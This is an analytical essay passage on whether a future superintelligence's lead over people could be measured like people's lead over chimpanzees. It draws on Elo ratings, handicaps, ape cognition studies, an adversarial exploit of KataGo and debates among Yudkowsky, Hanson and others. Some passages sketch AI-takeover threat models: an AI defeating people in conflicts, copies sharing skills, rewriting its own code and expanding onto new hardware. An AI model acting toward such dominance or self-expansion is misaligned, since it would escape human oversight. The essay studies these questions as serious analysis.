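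The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Mistakes in seeing what was in a picture made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

Because the designers looked for failures, these error rates are probably higher than the rates on easy questions in general. The errors are much harder to predict than KataGo's. None of the five best models failed every time on any group of related questions. Someone who bet that every answer would be wrong would lose at least 96% of the bets. A person could safely predict only that mistakes will be more common with pictures than with text.

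Even rare mistakes are useful to someone who can keep trying. If a model gets 3% of such questions wrong, independently each time, it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 questions. But this makes the model inefficient relative to a person only if the person would do better. The exam's designers aimed for tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a lower standard than being right 98% of the time.

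Efficiency also applies to one domain at a time. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An AI's mistake in counting mugs is no reason to expect a predictable error in that work.

### Whether efficiency matters

A party can dominate others even when they clearly see its errors. Arbital's entry on efficiency uses corporations as an example. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that keeping the executive was a mistake. The mistake continued because they had no way to profit by correcting it. The company was not efficient relative to those investors, but knowing about its error gave them little power over it.

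An error helps the weaker side only if that side can act on it, and only until the stronger side corrects it. The chimpanzees in Kansas City got over a wall, but the keepers ended the escape by exploiting the chimpanzees' predictable liking for treats. Unlike the chimpanzees, Wang and colleagues could practise against a frozen copy of their opponent, KataGo, that learned nothing from its losses. People could rehearse against a superintelligence in this way only if they controlled a copy of it.

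A commenter on the Arbital entry objected that little depends on whether an AI is "smarter in every way" than people, except how hard it would be for people to do anything useful. The commenter added that the safety problem would be easier if we assumed such an AI.

According to the reply, the assumption is often too strong, but the concept of efficiency is still useful. Enough cognitive power would plausibly produce efficiency, and the concept distinguishes superintelligences from corporations, which people sometimes describe as equally dangerous. It also provides a short answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will follow a plan that a person can see is foolish.

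That short answer depends on the assumption behind it. KataGo was far better at Go than any amateur, yet it could let an opponent capture a huge ring of stones that even an amateur would protect. Before 2022, a Go player might have argued that it would never make such a basic mistake.

KataGo is superhuman at Go without being efficient relative to people. Chess programs much stronger than any human can also make moves that a person correctly identifies as mistakes, a point conceded in the entry itself. Both cases count against the reply's further argument that an AI which is not efficient in any domain is unimportant because it could not even play superhuman chess.

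Another commenter offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew about, and by definition it would predict its own remaining errors better than people could, so people could never predict an error it had missed. The proof depends mainly on the second premise, but being better at a task does not guarantee being better at predicting one's own errors in it. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% in positions where people could see what was about to go wrong.

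The objection therefore holds with regard to danger. An AI could defeat people in most conflicts and still make some errors they could predict. Similarly, people control nearly everything about a zoo chimpanzee's life but sometimes leave a branch within its reach.

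## Whether the two gaps can be given comparable numbers

In any one domain, an agent either is or isn't efficient relative to someone, so we can't use efficiency to tell which of two gaps is larger. Four other measures might work: a rating difference from direct contests, the number of steps along a chain of intermediate players, the handicap that makes a contest even, and the prediction score. We can define one step in the chain as ten-to-one odds of beating the player below, which equals 400 Elo points.

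The table tries all four on both gaps. Existing game programs have a column of their own, because people can already play against them.

| Number | Chimpanzees and people | People and game programs | People and a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating difference | Values on single tasks. On five masked numerals, they run from a lead of about 370 points for a trained person to about 500 for Ayumu. Lower bound of 34 for adults who chased off attacking chimpanzees | Value: 400 points between a grandmaster and an early version of Leela | Nothing, because there is no opponent |
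| Steps along a chain | Value on one task: about half a step, through six-year-olds | Extrapolated value: about one step from Carlsen to Leela, through handicapped versions of the program | Nothing, because the top of the chain is missing |
| Equalising handicap | Value on one task, with the person as the weaker side: 15 to 30 times as long to study nine numerals | Value: roughly two extra stones for the best Go player | Nothing, because there is no opponent |
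| Prediction score | Values for single actions, mostly between 0 and 0.2 bits. Nothing for plans of several steps, for want of a test | A supposition only: 1.5 bits per move if a grandmaster could name half of a chess program's moves | Nothing, because there is nobody to predict |

The empty column rules out any common number for now, but it might be filled later. Developers can keep old versions of an AI and have each new version play them, so if a superintelligence ever exists, there will probably be a series of weaker programs below it, including some that people can beat. In Go, human players already form such a series. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes ranks that run from 30 to 20 kyu for beginners up to the ninth professional dan, and estimates that programs took about 25 years to cover most of them. There is no similar series between chimpanzees and people, because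 our closer relatives, such as *Homo erectus*, are all extinct.

Handicaps can also measure differences in a single game across a wide range of ability. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, received a two-stone head start from KataGo. Adding the 11 and the 2 would not show how far programs have come, because the child and Shin differ so much in strength.

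Even if every cell held a value, a 400-point lead over chimpanzees in a memory task would not be comparable to a 400-point lead over people in chess. Luck, draws and the length of a contest limit how large a lead can get, and they vary from game to game. A fair comparison needs one contest that chimpanzees, people and the AI can all enter. It has to be easy enough for a chimpanzee to win sometimes, but hard enough that the best people are still far from perfect.

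Ayumu's task is too easy to give the two gaps comparable numbers. One trained volunteer was right on 97% of trials with five numerals, and a simple program that stored the numerals' positions would be right every time. The program's lead would be infinite, although it needs hardly any intelligence. Chimpanzees, people and machines could all play matching pennies, but it has the opposite problem, because a person can hold any opponent to a tie on average by tossing a coin.

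### A chain through children

Children are the obvious players to put between chimpanzees and adults. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans lived in a care centre in Indonesia. None had seen the tests before, and each spent three to five hours on them with a human examiner. The tasks were either physical (space, quantities and causes) or social (learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what others see or intend).

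On physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, the children were right 74% of the time, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. This is evidence against the idea that people simply have more general intelligence than apes, which should have put the children ahead by a similar amount on both kinds of task.

The method used for Ayumu and the students can convert these ordinary test scores into a hypothetical contest between a child and a chimpanzee.

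| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans | Children's lead over chimpanzees, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% | about 700 |
| Working out what someone tried to do | 85% | 59% | 56% | about 240 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% | about 220 |
| Following a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% | about −100 |
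| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% | about −390 |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% | about 280 |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% | 0 |

The lead varies by almost 1,100 points within one set of tests on the same individuals. Guessing distorts it further. If the noise task had two hiding places, the children would have known the answer on 70% of trials and the chimpanzees on 22%, and the lead on that task would be about 370 points instead of 220. Herrmann and colleagues warn that, because of guessing, the percentages mean little by themselves. Lucky guesses could earn points on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which may have made the species look more alike on the physical tasks.

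They conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from their group. They also acknowledge that the real difference may be in understanding hidden causes, including other people's minds, since the children did better on the three causal tasks that did not involve using a tool. People designed and ran all the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. But the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects, and boldness did not predict their social scores.

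The toddlers' results do not yet link chimpanzees to adults. Adults would have to take the same tests, and they would presumably get nearly everything right. If adults were right 99% of the time on the noise task, their lead over the toddlers would be about 500 points, and at 99.9% it would be about 900. That 400-point difference would depend on how often adults lose concentration during an easy task. A better link would use harder tasks and a series of progressively older children, each of whom sometimes beats the next older one. Four children between the toddler and the adult would make five links. If each link were worth 400 points and rested on 100 games, the total would be 2,000 points, give or take about 270.

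The harder tasks must also test the same ability as the easy ones, or the sum of the links will be meaningless. Chimpanzees are much better than toddlers at using a stick but hardly ever copy a demonstration, so they are not equivalent to toddlers who stopped developing. With the same upper links, a chain that started from stick use would put chimpanzees almost 1,100 points closer to adults than one that started from learning by demonstration. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, so a chain built from social tasks could use a dog as the step between a chimpanzee and a child.

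Kaminski and colleagues' bucket game comes closest to a complete chain, because chimpanzees, six-year-olds and adults all played it. When players chose one of the two baited buckets, chimpanzees avoided the food their opponent knew about 59% of the time, six-year-olds 76% and adults 84%. By the same conversion, six-year-olds lead chimpanzees by about 137 points and adults lead six-year-olds by about 88, for a total of about 225, or just over half a step. Comparing adults directly with chimpanzees must give the same total because the conversion uses odds, so the match isn't evidence that the chain works. The chimpanzees also faced a different kind of opponent than the humans did.

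### One person, a village or a civilisation

Most of these figures compare one chimpanzee with one person. But people who say that chimpanzees are far below us are usually thinking of what humanity has done together, such as landing on the Moon. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that there are far more people than chimpanzees and that people communicate much better. The more of our success we attribute to population and writing, the less we can attribute to the individual brain. He also gives the natural reply that these causes work together. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra.

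An unaided individual is the weakest player the human side can choose. Whether that person beats a chimpanzee depends on the task, as the examples of the numerals and the stick show. Some commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* think such a person would hardly be superior. One writes that a child who grows up without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Another points to Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which describes European explorers who died in places where the local people knew how to survive.

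However, a child without a human upbringing is poor evidence of what humans can do without culture. Chollet had used such children as evidence that intelligence comes from culture, and MIRI's reply compares them to children who grow up without light. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly without anything to see, but this does not mean that the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. Our ancestors' children always had light, so natural selection never produced a brain that could develop without it, and the same may be true of human company. Nobody can therefore measure a person's abilities separately from the effects of culture.

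A human band with inherited tools is much stronger. Snares, for example, maimed about 30% of the adult chimpanzees at Sonso. But such a band does not win every encounter, since guards at Sebitoli chased off chimpanzee raiders in at most four of 14 recorded raids.

As the human side grows from one person to a civilisation, its power over chimpanzees increases, but there are fewer contests to calculate a rating from. A civilisation can clear the chimpanzees' forest without meeting one of them, so there is no contest to score.

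The same question arises for AI. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. A "speed" superintelligence thinks faster than people, a "collective" one consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system, and a "quality" one is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. A time handicap suits the first kind best. If an AI thinks like a person but a hundred times as fast, giving the person a hundred times as long should make the contest even. Extra time might never be enough against a quality superintelligence, just as a chimpanzee given a year to study a chessboard would still not know the rules.

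Today's AI models learn from text that civilisation has accumulated, so the nearest human counterpart to one AI system is a well-read person with a library, rather than an unaided individual. Many copies that share what they learn are more like a band. If they also ran their own factories and built their own computers, they would be more like a civilisation.

According to MIRI, it matters little whether we imagine a hundred agents or a single one, as long as they pursue goals coherently. That is reasonable for predicting who would win, but judging whether the two gaps are alike requires comparing individuals with individuals or groups with groups in both cases. Comparing a lone chimpanzee with a civilisation, and then a lone person with a single AI system, makes the ape–human gap look too large by comparison. In a real conflict, people, unlike chimpanzees, would face a superintelligence as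 a civilisation, with laboratories, armies and other AI systems on their side.

### Room above people

Yudkowsky's claim that the gap above us may be at least as large as the one below comes from his lecture chart. He placed the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continued far to the right. The line measured difference in brain design, so the village idiot and Einstein, who have the same brain parts, were close together. On the far right he put planet-sized computers, mostly from science fiction, and he admitted that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His factual argument is that human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over the meat, and are badly suited to much of what we now use them for. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration.

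This is good evidence that there is room above us, but it does not measure how much. The answer also depends on the unit. Slate Star Codex tries brain size, which ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in one sample of 46 men and is 275 to 500 in chimpanzees. By this admittedly weak measure, the range among people is about as wide as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, whereas on Yudkowsky's chart the range among people is tiny.

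Even with an agreed unit, which gap is larger can depend on whether we compare ratios or differences. The encephalisation quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mice and chimpanzees is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the gap between chimpanzees and people is larger as a difference (5 against 2). An AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees would score 12.5 by difference and 22.5 by ratio.

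Elo ratings avoid this ambiguity because they already turn ratios of odds into differences in points. Saying that an AI would lead people in a named contest by as many points as people lead chimpanzees is therefore a definite claim. The chart contains no such claim, so the measurements so far neither confirm nor refute the chart.

### Steps that happen only once

Vinding thinks the comparison is misleading because the ape–human gap consists largely of two steps from nothing to something. People acquired symbolic language, which they use to build theories, and they began to improve on their ancestors' technology. A machine could refine our physics but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some. Both steps also happened mostly through culture, after the first humans appeared, so they are weak evidence of what a better brain could do by itself.

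The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, disputes the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argues that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have sciences of mind that apply even to minds more capable than their own. The writer Ramez Naam gives the example of a computer that uses all the energy of a star. Nobody has built one, but people can already use physics to calculate how much computing it could do.

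If Hanson is right, chimpanzees fail to predict people in a different way from how people would fail to predict a superintelligence. On many questions about people, a chimpanzee makes no forecast that anyone could score, while a person could state odds on almost any question about a superintelligence and get a score, though perhaps a low one. But knowing a superintelligence's general limits would help a person only a little in predicting its next action. People who know the rules of chess still lose to Stockfish, and people in 1517 had language and abstract thought, but an air conditioner would still have baffled them.

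In reply to the once-only argument, Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed thresholds but doubts that such a young species has fully crossed them. People pass on knowledge slowly and with many errors, while AI systems could copy complete skills from each other. He suggests we might be 1% of the way across the communication threshold.

He also gives a counterargument, that going from passing on 0% of knowledge to passing on 1% might matter more than going from 1% to 100%. Suppose a group's power is its size multiplied by the share of knowledge its members pass on. A thousand people who pass on 1% then have a power of 10, and beat a hundred million chimpanzees who pass on nothing. But a thousand AI copies that pass on everything have a power of only 1,000, against 1,000,000 for a hundred million people who pass on 1%. More than a million copies would reverse that result, so in this example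 the outcome depends on how many copies the AI's owners can afford to run. Yudkowsky adds that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain if the first step mattered more.

Another supposed threshold is generality, the ability to think about anything that anyone can think about. Yudkowsky finds this version weaker, because some people probably cannot understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could work through the steps of a program that does understand it, but still would not understand it themselves. He expects further thresholds, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code or to expand onto new hardware.

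The ambiguity between ratios and differences affects this dispute too. A step from nothing to something is infinitely large as a ratio but may be small as a difference. Vinding says that later refinements "cannot be compared" with the first step, but this is hard to assess without knowing whether the comparison is of ratios or differences.

Two shorter exchanges discuss the same point. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a forum post, suggests that if culture explains most of our advantage, we should perhaps expect AI geniuses rather than AI gods. The reply is that AI systems can pass on knowledge far better than people can, so their advantage should be larger. In a written discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo says he used to be persuaded that AI would take off because humans did. He changed his mind because he thinks a sharp cultural shift caused part of the human leap, and that nothing like it will happen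 when people train AIs.

All these arguments are about whether the size of the ape–human gap is evidence about the gap between humans and a future AI. Even if the once-only argument is correct, people could still play against such an AI and calculate its lead, though they couldn't predict it from their own lead over chimpanzees.

### Chimpanzees and leopards

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* tests the inference that greater intelligence always brings control by comparing chimpanzees with leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer, but they do not dominate leopards or control the forest, and leopards sometimes kill them. The author suspects that people crossed a threshold that no other animal has crossed, and leaves open whether there is another between people and AI.

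This example also shows that a win rate doesn't measure intelligence alone, since a leopard's success owes a lot to its teeth and claws. A rating based on fatal encounters might well put leopards above chimpanzees. That rating would be valid for such contests, but it would rank the two in the wrong order by intelligence. The same caution applies to rating people with guns or an AI that controls a power station.

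One commenter proposes weapons better than any animal's teeth as the threshold, another shelter and stored food, and a third the ability to pass on knowledge. A fourth thinks the next threshold might be living indefinitely and making copies of oneself, which software could do easily. With only one known case, nobody can tell which proposal is right. The leopard example therefore weakens the inference from one gap to the other, but it is equally compatible with a second threshold that would put AI as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

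One commenter objects to using contests as a measure. Chess and Go have a winner and a loser, but in many real conflicts both sides can gain or both can lose. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly removes the steering wheel beats a cleverer opponent, who then has no better choice than to swerve. A win rate also leaves out how often the drivers crash, which is the most important result. The objection applies to ratings and handicaps in such conflicts, for either gap, but not to the prediction score, since one driver can still forecast whether the other will swerve.

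### More than one dimension

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the scale itself. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list and weight them. One reasonable weighting might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable one would give a very different number. They expect AI to remain "strange", with abilities far above ours alongside mistakes that few people would make.

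The comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees depends on how the tasks are weighted. The two are level if social tasks get no weight. The toddlers lead by 19 percentage points if social tasks get half the weight, and by 38 if they get all of it. If only stick use counts, the chimpanzees lead by 51 points.

Chollet had gone further and denied that general intelligence exists. MIRI replied that some ways of solving problems are still more general than others, and illustrated this with forecasts of coin flips. One forecaster always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule, which after *M* heads and *N* tails gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule will be nearly as good as the fixed forecast after a couple of hundred flips. Unlike the fixed forecast, it will also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.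 A person is more general still, and will notice if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails.

The prediction score measures these advantages. On the repeating pattern, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and gains about 0.08 bits per flip over a forecaster who always gives 50%, while the person gains a full bit. On the 73% coin, both gain about 0.16 bits, and no superintelligence could do better, because the rest is chance. Sotala makes the same point about weather and human societies, where small errors grow over time and limit how far ahead anyone can forecast. He adds that people are not necessarily close to these limits.

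So the person is ahead by 0.92 bits in one setting and by nothing in the other, and no single figure describes the advantage. But the person does at least about as well in both, so any weighting of the two settings puts the person about level or ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows this kind of ranking, since they agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any measure.

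Their argument rules out a single overall number for either gap, but not a number for one named task, such as a lead in Go at a stated time limit. Numbers of this kind could measure both gaps if chimpanzees, people and an AI ever took part in the same contest. The argument also allows a ranking. If an AI outperformed people in nearly every field, almost any weighting of the fields would put it first, though the size of its lead would depend on the weighting.
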